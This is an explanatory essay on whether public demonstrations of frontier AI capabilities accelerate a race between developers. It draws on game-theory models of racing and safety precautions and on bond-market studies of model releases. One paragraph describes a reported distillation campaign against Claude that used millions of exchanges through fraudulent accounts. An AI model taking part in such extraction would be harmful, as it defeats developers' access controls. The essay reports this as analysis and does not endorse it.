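# Whether publishing demonstrations of frontier AI capabilities accelerates an AI race

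## What a capability demonstration is, and how one could speed up a race

The AI company Anthropic said in *Core views on AI safety* (March 8, 2023) that it mostly does not publish research that makes models better at tasks in general, because it does not want to speed up the growth of AI capabilities. It also said that it aims "to be thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities (even without publication)". Anthropic had trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research before offering it to the public.

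A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. A capability demonstration is any public showing of what a model can do, such as an announcement, a test score, a solved problem or a released product, even if the developer does not explain how it built the model. Anthropic's caution is therefore a little puzzling at first, because a company that keeps its methods secret seems to give its rivals nothing to work with.

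But rivals learn from results too. When one developer shows a model doing something no model has done before, every other developer, their investors and governments learn at the same time that it is possible and that someone else did it first. Anthropic feared that rapid progress could set off races in which companies or nations deploy AI systems before they are trustworthy. A race, in this sense, is a contest to reach a capability first, in which developers or states are tempted to sacrifice safety for speed.

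### What a developer can make public

A bare claim or a test score is the least revealing thing a developer can publish. In April 2026 Anthropic published results for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was keeping from general use. Mythos came first on 17 of the 18 benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) that Anthropic reported, according to R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* (2026). On SWE-bench Pro, a software-engineering test, it scored 77.8, against 57.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. A rival that believes those scores learns how far behind it is and in which skills, but nothing about how to catch up.

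A developer can also publish a model's output without releasing the model. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI did this in September 2026 when it revealed that an unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which are among the most famous questions in mathematics. Outsiders can check a proof without access to the model, so it is much harder to dismiss than a benchmark score. But rivals can't see how many failed attempts came before it, what those attempts cost, or how much a human steered the model.

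Releasing a model means letting people outside the developer use it, through a product, a paid interface or downloadable weights. Even without the weights, a rival can put its own questions to the model, learn where it is strong and where it fails, and keep the answers. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed reverse-engineering a firm's products, watching how the firm works and hiring its staff among the ordinary ways a competitor gains on it.

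A model's weights are its trained numerical parameters, and an open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. A rival that has the weights already has the capability and doesn't need to reproduce it. The rival can also study the model's internals and train it further. But it may still lack the training data and procedure, and without them it could struggle to build a more capable successor.

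The method is that recipe, and a developer can publish it with or without a model. The Chinese company DeepSeek published both the weights and a description of its method when it released R1 in January 2025. Some observers doubted that start-ups with less money could repeat DeepSeek's success. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped* (2025) reports that Kimi K2 settled that doubt in July, and that Z.ai, Qwen and MiniMax followed.

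### How a demonstration could speed rivals up

An existence proof is the information that something can be done, separate from any information about how to do it. The classic statement of this idea is in *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, a chapter by the mathematician Norbert Wiener from the early Cold War. Wiener thought the United States had given away the only secret of the atomic bomb worth keeping, which was that a bomb was possible. He wrote that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is "already some fifty per cent of his way toward that answer". He was thinking of codebreaking, where the most useful thing to know about an intercepted message is that it isn't gibberish.

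Wiener's fifty percent is a figure of speech. How much rivals learn from an existence proof must depend on how much they doubted the result beforehand. Anthropic argued in 2023 that models improve predictably as developers use more computation on them, and a rival that already believes this learns very little from seeing a bigger model do better. It learns more from a capability that many people had thought out of reach. Wiener also assumed that enough places had the talent and laboratories for others to follow within a few years. An AI developer without enough advanced chips can be convinced that a capability is possible and still be unable to reproduce it.

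A demonstration often also hints at which approach works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning model", which works through a problem in many steps before it answers. OpenAI did not publish the training recipe, but everyone could see the general idea, and Mint's *Why Chinese AI has stunned the world* describes the race to copy it that followed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said a few months later, "It is (relatively) easy to copy something that you know works." The people who copy an idea may already have known about it. Bostrom uses the term "attention hazard" for cases where merely drawing attention to a potent idea raises the risk, even though the idea is already in print. The attention shows people which of many possible avenues to try.

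Demonstrations can also speed up a race less directly, by attracting money. An impressive model shows investors and customers that AI is worth funding or buying, and their money can go to any developer, including one that was not competing before. The usual example is ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. But a demonstration can also discourage investment. After R1's release, investors began to ask whether leading was still profitable, as Mint's *Why ‘distillation’ has become the scariest word for AI companies* reported. The venture capitalist Mike Volpi wondered whether being on the cutting edge made economic sense "if it costs eight times as much as the fast follower". A demonstration that following is cheap could attract followers while deterring those who fund frontier development.

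A demonstration can make rivals afraid of falling behind even if it reveals no technical information. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) draws on the study of arms races to describe how one state's display of a new capability puts pressure on its rivals to match it, and how the resulting cycle of action and reaction hardens each side's view of the other. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, expressed this pressure bluntly in September 2026 when, as Axios reported, he said the US could not pause its AI development "because the Chinese won't pause". Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn of a similar effect among companies in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, where a developer that reveals a large shift of computing power toward internal use might push competitors to speed up their own internal AI research. A claim alone can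 have as much effect as a finished product if rivals believe it. A rival that is already going as fast as it can cannot speed up in response, but it can still cut corners.

The remaining way to copy is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models to get smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can do the same by sending a released model an enormous number of prompts and training on the answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this to Claude, with more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

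This is a very fast reaction to a model's release, but competitors cannot distill a model from a published test score. Even with open access, distillation has limits. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* carried a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents. The review found that distillation is in mainstream industrial use, but noted that it cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.

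### How a demonstration could slow rivals down

A rival that sees how far ahead the leader is may slow down or give up. Economists have studied this since the 1980s in models where firms watch each other's progress, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) cites several in which firms that fall behind become discouraged. *Information Hazards in AI Races*, a formal model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, finds that developers compete less when they discover a wide gap between them. Open information also keeps a developer from racing because it wrongly believes it is behind.

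The same information can reveal that two developers are nearly level, which may make them compete harder. Developers that are behind don't always give up, either. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) cites economic work on the conditions under which a trailing company invests to catch up. Bostrom raises a further doubt in the context of weapons research, where secrets may leak faster the wider the gap is. If they do, a leader that rushes ahead ends up with the same lead as before, and both sides reach the more destructive weapons sooner.

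A demonstration can also make danger visible. According to Rediff's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Launch Advanced AI; Astra Sparks Monitoring Concerns* (2026), OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's own safety framework, and that it had delayed parts of the release by several weeks to build stronger protections. OpenAI was responding to its own model, and a rival that saw the same capabilities might not hold back.

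Regulators might force a developer to be more careful. Charnock and colleagues expect that a developer could attract scrutiny by disclosing how little its staff oversee its internal models. They also think a developer that shows its careful practices can make competitors want to look equally careful. Both kinds of pressure depend on people believing what they are shown, and competitors have a reason to doubt it. In *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, each of two labs has private evidence of danger and decides whether to share it. A lab that suspects its rival of exaggerating may not act on evidence of real danger.

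### Three separate questions

People tend to conflate three questions about a capability demonstration: whether it speeds up AI progress, whether it makes competitors take more risk, and whether its net effect is bad. Evidence that the answer to one is yes is often not evidence that the answer to another is.

Acceleration here means that a given capability arrives earlier than it otherwise would have. Some acceleration may come at the expense of later progress. If there is an overhang, meaning a stock of unused easy improvements, a burst of investment can use them up quickly, so that progress is slower afterward.

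Risk-taking concerns how developers behave while pursuing a capability, including how long they test, what safeguards they build, and what they agree to sell. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* explains that a company spends on responsible development only until the next dollar would earn more elsewhere, and that competition can lower the amount it spends before reaching that point. Progress can speed up without greater risk-taking, and risk-taking can increase without faster progress. A developer that responds to a rival's demonstration by buying more chips, while keeping its testing schedule, reaches the next capability sooner without lowering its safety standards. One that cuts two months of testing from a finished model puts the public at more risk but doesn't develop the capability any sooner.

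Even if the answer to both questions is clearly yes, the net effect is not necessarily bad, because demonstrations also inform people who need to know. Anthropic said in 2023 that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, somebody has to produce compelling evidence of it. Charnock and colleagues think outsiders can hardly oversee models they know nothing about. Judging whether these benefits outweigh the harm requires some way to measure the harm.

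### What would have happened anyway

The counterfactual effect of a demonstration is the difference between what happened after it and what would have happened without it. Suppose a company called Alder demonstrates a new capability, and its rival Birch reaches the same capability 14 months later. If Birch would have taken 18 months without the demonstration, then the demonstration accelerated Birch by 4 months.

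An observer can see only that Birch took 14 months, not how long it would have taken without the demonstration. Someone who knows that Birch lacked the capability in January and had it 14 months later may attribute the whole change to Alder. But Birch might have taken 14 months anyway, in which case the demonstration had no effect. Spending figures have the same problem. Suppose Birch spent \$1 billion on computing in the year before the demonstration and \$2.4 billion in the year after. If it would have spent \$2 billion in the second year anyway, the demonstration accounts for only \$0.4 billion of the \$1.4 billion increase.

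This mistake is especially easy to make in AI, because other developers would have kept progressing without the demonstration. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) explains that as developers learn to get the same performance from less computation, actors with smaller budgets can do what only the largest investors could do before. Dates can mislead over short periods too. Meta introduced its Muse Spark model on April 8, 2026, one day after Anthropic published the Mythos scores. Meta might conceivably have picked the day with Mythos in mind, but it could not have trained a frontier model in one day.

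The 18-month figure is an estimate of what would have happened without Alder's demonstration, which nobody observed. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* treats "what would people have tried anyway?" as the main thing to settle before deciding what to share, and adds that the question is harder to answer when each player acts on what it expects the others to do. If a third company, Cedar, was going to show the same capability in April regardless, then without Alder's demonstration Birch would have got the news three months later and might have arrived in month 15. In that case, Alder's silence would have delayed Birch by one month rather than four. The delay might have been even shorter because, as Bostrom points out, an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may infer that the idea is valuable.

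Birch has caught up four months sooner, shrinking Alder's lead from 18 months to 14, but the capability already existed in January. The frontier moves faster only if Birch goes on to reach a further capability before anyone otherwise would have, or if Alder hurries its next model because Birch is closer behind.

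## What formal models say about revealing capabilities in a race

Whether the leading developer hurries depends on how close behind its rival is, and on whether the leader knows this. Game theorists have built several models around these two factors, most of them about risk-taking. In the best-known models, a "more dangerous" race is one in which the winner takes fewer precautions. These models don't include when the race ends, so they can't be used to tell whether anyone would finish sooner.

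### A race that the highest score always wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions reduce performance, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works properly with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

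A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* ("enmity") is how much the team minds a rival's victory. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose there are two teams, they know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by a gap Δ. The leader wants to be as careful as it can without tempting the follower to overtake. The reasoning goes like this:

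- If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ. Its AI then succeeds with about that probability, so overtaking is worth about *s* − Δ.
- If the follower lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*) × *s*.
- Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile as long as *s* is at most Δ/*e*.

In equilibrium, where neither team gains by changing its choice alone, the leader's safety level is Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

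When enmity is 0.9 and the gap between leader and follower is a wide 0.72, the leader's safety level is 0.8 and the risk of disaster is 20%. If the gap narrows to 0.09, the safety level falls to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90%. At a gap of 0.9 or more, the leader takes every precaution and there is no risk. The follower loses the race in all three cases, but it makes the first two dangerous just by being close enough to threaten the leader.

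News about the gap can therefore make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on what the gap turns out to be. To find the effect on average, Armstrong and colleagues compared three states of information. In the unknown state, no team knows even its own capability. In the private state, each team knows only its own. In the public state, every team knows every capability. This table gives the average risk of disaster with two teams, worked out from their formulas:

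| Enmity (*e*) | Range of capability (μ) | Unknown | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The unknown state is always the safest, but a developer can't create it by keeping quiet, because it still knows what its own models can do. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI teams in 2013 were close to the unknown state, since they knew their resources but not how hard AI would be. For a demonstration, the relevant comparison is between private and public information, and which is safer depends on the formal model's parameters. At an enmity of 0.5, public information makes the race safer when μ is 1 and more dangerous when μ is 2.

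As the range of capability, μ, widens, making capabilities public eventually becomes more dangerous than keeping them private. When capabilities are private, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team wins only if every other team is weak too. With two teams, the chance of that falls as 1/μ². When capabilities are public, even a very strong leader cuts corners if another team is close behind, and the chance of a close race falls only as 1/μ.

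Armstrong and colleagues wrote in their abstract that danger increases the more teams know about each other, which is a stronger claim than their results support. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a model of two states that choose between racing and pausing, still summarizes the earlier finding in similar terms, as the danger of "knowing too much about a rival's progress".

### When the leader can lose

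In this model, even the smallest lead guarantees a win. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) thought this was unrealistic because research involves luck. Their model has two competitors and keeps the payoffs and the three states of information, but makes the winner partly random. The competitor with the higher score wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead)), where the lead is the difference between the two scores.

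*m* is the race's decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead determines the winner. When *m* is 0, the race is a coin toss. A competitor with a lead of 0.1 wins 62% of the time when *m* is 5, 73% when *m* is 10, and 99% when *m* is 50. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the case where *m* is infinite.

Luck makes cutting corners on safety less attractive. The effect is clearest when two competitors are exactly level and know it. In the original model, they abandon all precautions and disaster is certain. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, they choose a safety level of 2/(*e* × *m*), up to a maximum of 1, where *e* is enmity and a lower *m* means luck matters more. With an enmity of 0.9, the risk of disaster is 78% when *m* is 10, 26% when *m* is 3, and zero once *m* is below about 2.2.

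Revealing capabilities leads competitors to take fewer risks if they turn out to be far apart, but to cut safety if they turn out to be close. If capabilities stay private, neither effect occurs, but weak competitors keep taking risks because they can't tell whether their rival is weak too. As decisiveness falls, competitors who know they are evenly matched quickly become careful, while those who don't know their rival's capabilities change much more slowly.

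Which effect is larger depends on *m*. Emery-Xu and colleagues calculated that, with an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, public information is safer than private information when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous when *m* is above 6. As *m* approaches 0, the race becomes perfectly safe whether information is public or private. At *m* = 6, a competitor with a lead of 0.1 wins only 65% of the time, but one that drops every precaution against an equally capable rival that keeps them all wins 99.8% of the time.

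The figure of 6 applies only to those settings, and high decisiveness isn't always enough to make public information worse. With the same enmity and μ, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, in which *m* is infinite, give a risk of 49.5% in both states. Public information remains worse in that limit only if μ is large enough. The journal article prints a condition for this that contains a cube, (*e* + 1)³, but the original formulas lead to a square. At an enmity of 0.5, the correct threshold is a μ of about 1.67, not the 2.42 that the printed condition implies.

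The versions of the paper also describe the result differently. In the 2022 draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager wrote that public information is more dangerous only at "extreme values" of decisiveness, although they also put the threshold at 6 there. The journal abstract uses the phrase "except under high decisiveness", and the body of the article also requires high enmity. The draft contains a proposition that the unknown state is at least as safe as the public one, but the matching proposition in the journal article compares the unknown state only with the private one. In a plain-language summary, Emery-Xu and colleagues advised readers not to rely too heavily on any one model, including theirs.

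The paper acknowledges that a race's decisiveness is hard to quantify, and infers it from how sure the participants are about what will work. Decisiveness can also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942 the US could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take, and the work had become secret. The 2022 draft suggested that AI could be highly decisive if it can be built by scaling up known methods with more computing power, in which case developers would reduce risk by obscuring their performance. If the path is still unclear, openness is safer. So when scaling is predictable, rivals learn less from each demonstration, but they may have more reason to cut corners when they find they are close.

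Emery-Xu and colleagues also relaxed the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. With safety sharing, overall safety is a weighted average of the winner's and loser's safety levels. This is more realistic if a losing developer also runs dangerous tests or deploys a dangerous model. Safety sharing makes the race riskier because each competitor bears less of the consequences of its own carelessness, and because losers tend to be weaker and more reckless than winners. In the unknown state with an enmity of 0.9, giving the two sides equal weight cuts their safety level by 45%, unless that level started high enough that they can still take every precaution.

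Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with Cold War cases. The space race is their example of a close race with public information. The US government had a satellite program but had not hurried it. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, President Eisenhower gave the delayed Vanguard project new priority, and the US had a satellite in orbit by the end of January. Their example of a close race with private information is South Africa, which secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without prompting its rivals to start programs. These cases fit the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them for that purpose. The US was already working on a satellite, so the short delay after Sputnik is weak evidence of how much time the launch saved.

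A wide gap may also be unsafe. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gain knowledge over time and can either deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. A state that is far behind gives up on winning and waits. But if enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it gambles on deploying early, and the risk of disaster falls if it catches up. In the paper's analogy, runners who are neck and neck near the end of a race have little reason to cheat and those who are hopelessly behind accept defeat, but those a little way back cheat because it is their only chance of winning. On this view, a demonstration that reveals a moderate lead could be more dangerous than one that reveals a tie.

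### Who joins the race

All of these models fix the number of competitors in advance. Economists who study research contests also examine who enters and how hard the entrants work. When a rival shows that a capability is possible, an outsider has a reason to enter, but the rival's lead is a reason to stay out.

Suppose a company called Birch has not started on a new kind of AI product. Entering would cost \$1.5 billion, and winning the market would be worth \$10 billion. Birch thinks there is a 25% chance the product is feasible at all, and a 50% chance it would win if so. Its expected winnings are \$1.25 billion, less than the cost of entering, so it stays out. Then a competitor, Alder, demonstrates a working prototype. Birch is now sure the product is feasible, and it enters if it thinks its chance of winning is above 15%. If Alder's lead is so large that Birch puts its chance at 10%, Birch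 still stays out.

Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a 2019 model by Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir to support the claim that even a proof-of-concept demonstration could increase competition. According to their 2022 draft, laggards in that model work harder when they don't know how their rivals are doing than when they know they are behind. A leader that hides a large lead may therefore keep its rivals working. But the draft also cites a 1994 model by Baik in which the weaker player puts in more effort when both sides know each other's strength.

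News of a large lead discourages entry mainly when the winner takes everything. If coming second in Birch's market were worth \$3 billion, entering with a 10% chance of winning would be worth \$3.7 billion, and Birch would enter. Commercial AI looks more like this case, because a developer that arrives late can still sell its model. A commercial demonstration therefore probably attracts more competitors than it drives away.

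A demonstration could raise risk more by attracting new competitors than by revealing information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, moving from private to public information raises the risk for two teams from 33% to 42%. Going from two teams to five, with information public, raises it from 42% to 67%. This generously assumes that newcomers are as capable on average as the existing teams. Fragmentation could also make the industry less careful. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, also from 2026, in which fragmentation shifts a fixed pool of the industry's resources toward speed. That model leaves out the possibility that a demonstration brings in new investors and enlarges the pool.

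### Races that firms can slow or stop

Two models from 2026 do include time. The first, Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, studies two firms that advance at a constant speed until they decide to stop for good. The further the leading firm gets, the higher the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Each firm learns whether its rival has stopped, rather than how capable it is.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain ceiling, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and stop too. If firms learn of a stop too slowly, there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Fudenberg and Koh call transparency "double-edged" when firms are unsure whether their rival is rational, because a firm that will hear quickly about a rival's stop loses little by waiting for the rival to stop first. At intermediate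 levels of trust, the temptation to wait can eliminate an equilibrium in which both would have stopped early, until news becomes fast enough to restore it.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same economists, lets firms slow down without stopping. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and firms can either race ahead of it or advance only as fast as it does. Each firm deploys what it builds after a fixed lag, and its rival sees the work only then. A firm that secretly speeds up can use that lag to build a lead its rival never makes up.

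In this model, the effect of secrecy depends on how dangerous racing is. If the danger is low, firms won't pace themselves however open they are. If it is high enough, they can do so even with a long lag before they see each other's unreleased models. In between, they can sustain pacing only if the lag is short, and the lower the danger, the shorter it must be. With the profit and discount rates from one of the paper's illustrations and a constant level of danger, the longest workable lag is 0.61 units of time when the hazard rate is 0.9, and 0.09 when it is 0.6. Announcing a finished product doesn't help much, because by then the lag is over.

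Experiments could test whether people behave as these formal models predict. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), people and AI models played a game in which companies race each other. Each round, a company chooses safe development, which advances it 1 step, or unsafe development, which advances it 1.5. Over an average race of nine rounds, a company that always chooses unsafe development advances 13.5 steps instead of 9, but runs a higher risk of losing everything it has earned. People's strategies varied more than those of the AI models, which tended to extremes. The experiment varied how dangerous the race was, but not whether companies could see their rival's capability, so it didn't test the effect of disclosure.

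### How a real demonstration differs

In the public state of these models, both teams learn both capabilities. A real demonstration is one-sided, because after Alder shows its AI system, Birch knows both companies' capabilities but Alder still knows only its own. If Birch is far behind, it may relax, but Alder doesn't learn that it has room to be more careful. So Alder's demonstration could increase the danger if the companies are close, without reducing it as much as mutual disclosure would if they are far apart.

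The models also assume that information about capability teaches a follower how far behind it is, but not how to build better AI. If a demonstration hints at which approach works, the gap shrinks. In the first model, the risk was 20% with an enmity of 0.9 and a gap of 0.72. If the follower learns enough from the demonstration to halve that gap, the leader's safety level falls to 0.4 and the risk rises to 60%. If the leader is far enough ahead, losing some of its lead doesn't raise the risk, which stays at zero when the gap shrinks from 1.8 to 1.

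Finally, in the models, competitors believe what they learn and nobody chooses what to reveal. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager list the lack of choice over what to reveal as a limit of their work in an August 2023 manuscript. In the 2022 draft, they noted that capability demonstrations bring prestige and attention that a firm may need to raise money, but also help its competitors. A firm that needs money has a reason to show only its best results and to exaggerate them.

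Exaggeration can backfire, as it did in the missile race of the 1950s. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Soviet Union hoped the US would give up on a race it seemed to be losing, but the US sped up instead. They argue that the US might have held back if the Soviet Union had offered proof. But the US Air Force already estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so proof might only have alarmed it more, as one would expect of the capable laggard in Stafford and colleagues' model. By 1961, when the US learned that its estimates were wrong, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

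## How financial markets respond to model releases

The game-theory models assume that people learn something when a developer reveals a capability. Financial markets offer a way to check whether this is true of investors. An investor who learns something important about the future of AI can profit by trading on it before others do, and that trading moves prices.

An event study compares how prices move around a dated event with how they usually move. Suppose a company's shares rise 3% in the two days around a rival's release. If they normally move in line with the market, and the market rose 1%, researchers attribute the other 2% to the release. They then repeat the calculation for dates when nothing special happened to see whether 2% is unusual. If one in three of those dates also shows a move that large, the release may have had no effect.

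A single model release shows little about how markets respond, because other news can move prices on the same days. Across 30 releases, unrelated news should raise prices about as often as it lowers them, so most of its effect cancels out, unless releases tend to coincide with some other kind of news. Researchers also have to decide how many days to include around each release. A longer window captures earlier leaks and slow reactions, but also more unrelated news. Prices respond only to surprises, so if investors already expect a very capable model, its release may not move prices at all.

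### Government bonds around 30 releases

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined whether the US government bond market reacts to model releases. The July 2026 version of their paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major new version of its flagship model.

The study uses bonds because share prices are harder to interpret. A share can rise because investors expect higher profits or because they value future money more. A government bond pays fixed amounts, so the first reason doesn't apply. If investors think AI could transform the economy, they should change how much they value a payment in 2045, even one unrelated to AI.

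A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer gets by holding the bond until it pays out, and it falls when the bond's price rises. On average, yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities around a model release and stayed lower for about six weeks. A fall of 0.1 percentage points raises the price of a bond that makes a single payment in 20 years by about 2%. Yields began falling 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Some outsiders had access to the models by then or soon after. The evaluation group METR, for example, got access to GPT-4.5 a week before its release.

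Some releases are disappointing news about AI progress. To separate these from the rest, Andrews and Farboodi used Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. They looked at the median forecast of when someone will first announce a general AI system, defined by a demanding conversation test, several knowledge tests and robotic skills. The forecast date moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier. The changes around the other 13 were smaller and could easily have been chance.

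Many other things moved bond yields in these three years, so Andrews and Farboodi ran three tests of whether chance could explain the results:

- **Random dates.** They drew random dates from the same calendar years 5,000 times, and counted how often these produced a change as extreme as the real one. This assumes that releases within a year don't influence each other's timing, which is false if developers hurry out a model when a rival releases one.
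- **Shifted yields.** They kept the release dates fixed and slid the whole series of yields backward and forward by up to 199 trading days. This allows for releases that cluster together. But it needs a lot of later data, so it leaves out releases after July 7, 2025.
- **Ranking.** They checked whether the releases that moved the Metaculus forecast most also moved yields most.

The table gives the probability of a result at least this extreme if releases had no effect, corrected for the number of bonds tested. Researchers usually want a figure below 0.05.

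| Releases | Test | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Random dates | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All 30 | Shifted yields | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 (forecast moved earlier) | Random dates | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 17 (forecast moved earlier) | Shifted yields | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 (forecast moved later) | Random dates | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| 13 (forecast moved later) | Shifted yields | 1.000 | 1.000 |
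| All 30 | Ranking | 0.003 | 0.441 |

There is fairly strong evidence that yields fell in the shorter window, but much weaker evidence that they stayed down for six weeks.

A few unusual events could also produce a pattern like this. GPT-4 and the first Claude came out on March 14, 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, when investors had other reasons to buy safe bonds. Andrews and Farboodi found similar results after dropping any single date. Dropping two or three dates never reversed the direction of the result, though some combinations made it statistically insignificant. For longer-term bonds, the fall around the 17 releases also remained when they controlled for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news.

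The division into 17 and 13 is less reliable. It depends on how the forecast moved in the 15 trading days before and after a release, and other AI news in those weeks could have moved both the forecast and the bonds.

The same method shows no clear movement in the S&P 500 or in the shares of Nvidia, whose chips several of the leading developers use. If investors thought each release would lead to much more spending on chips, Nvidia's shares would probably rise. But they are volatile enough to hide a modest effect.

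### Why yields might fall

Standard theory predicts that yields should rise if people expect AI to transform their lives. People who expect AI to make them rich have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, and people who expect it to kill them also have little reason to save. Less saving and more borrowing push interest rates up.

In the simplest economic model, falling yields mean that a release made investors expect slower growth in consumption, or a lower chance of an extreme outcome such as catastrophe or unlimited abundance. Andrews and Farboodi calculated that the average release would have to lower expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to 1.47 points for growth or 2.93 points for the chance of an extreme outcome. It is hard to believe that three years of rapid AI progress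 led investors to expect growth to be a point and a half slower. An earlier version of the paper, which covered only releases in 2023 and 2024, already used this kind of model to interpret the results, but the 2026 version describes some of the model's assumptions as implausible and discusses several alternatives.

Two of these concern who gets the gains from AI. If shareholders get them, people who rely on wages and hold safe bonds may expect to become poorer, and save more. Or the gains may go to wealthy households, which save a large part of any extra income and put some of it into bonds. In both cases, yields can fall even though investors expect the economy as a whole to grow faster.

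Yields may also fall after model releases because AI makes US government debt safer. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) argue that faster growth raises tax revenue much more than it raises spending. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would add \$1.3 trillion to the value of the debt and lower yields by about 0.7 percentage points, although another passage gives 1.01 points for the same scenario. In the earlier sample of 17 releases, they measured a fall of 0.09 points in the ten-year yield over fifteen days. On the lower estimate, about 0.013 points of extra annual growth would explain that fall. If safer debt were the reason, the price of insurance against a US government default should also have fallen, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in it.

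The fall in bond yields also bears directly on acceleration. Good news about AI should make companies want to invest more, and their extra borrowing should raise yields. Companies may still have planned to invest more, because extra saving could have outweighed the extra borrowing, but the bond market provides no evidence that they did.

None of these explanations clearly accounts for why yields didn't rise around the 13 releases that seemed to be bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that those releases weren't really bad news. Forecasts on a different Metaculus question, about whether human-level AI will exist before 2040, suggest that the 13 were good news, but less so than the 17. The forecast probability rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the 13 releases and 1.3 points around the 17.

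### Open-weight and closed releases

Nearly all the models in the original bond study were closed, meaning that their developers did not release the weights. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) extended the sample to 47 releases, 23 of them open-weight. The additions included models from Meta, Alibaba and the French company Mistral.

Closed and open-weight releases had opposite effects on the yield of 30-year bonds. From 15 trading days before a closed release to 15 after it, the yield fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points. Around an open-weight release, it rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points. When Björkegren pooled all 47 releases, the average effect was close to zero.

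The evidence is stronger for the fall around closed releases than for the rise around open ones. A fall that large would occur by chance at most 1% of the time, and a rise that large 4% to 8% of the time. The rise was hard to distinguish from the general trend when Björkegren controlled for other news or used a window of only five days on either side of a release. The difference between open and closed releases was less affected by these changes.

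Openness might not be the cause, since open-weight models also tend to be less capable than closed ones and many come from China. But Björkegren found no comparable difference when dividing the releases by test score, by distance from the best existing model or, for open models, by whether the developer was Chinese.

It also made no difference whether the Metaculus forecast had moved to an earlier date, which conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's main result. The different samples may explain the disagreement. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek to their sample, yields still fell around releases that moved the forecast to an earlier date, but the result was less statistically significant.

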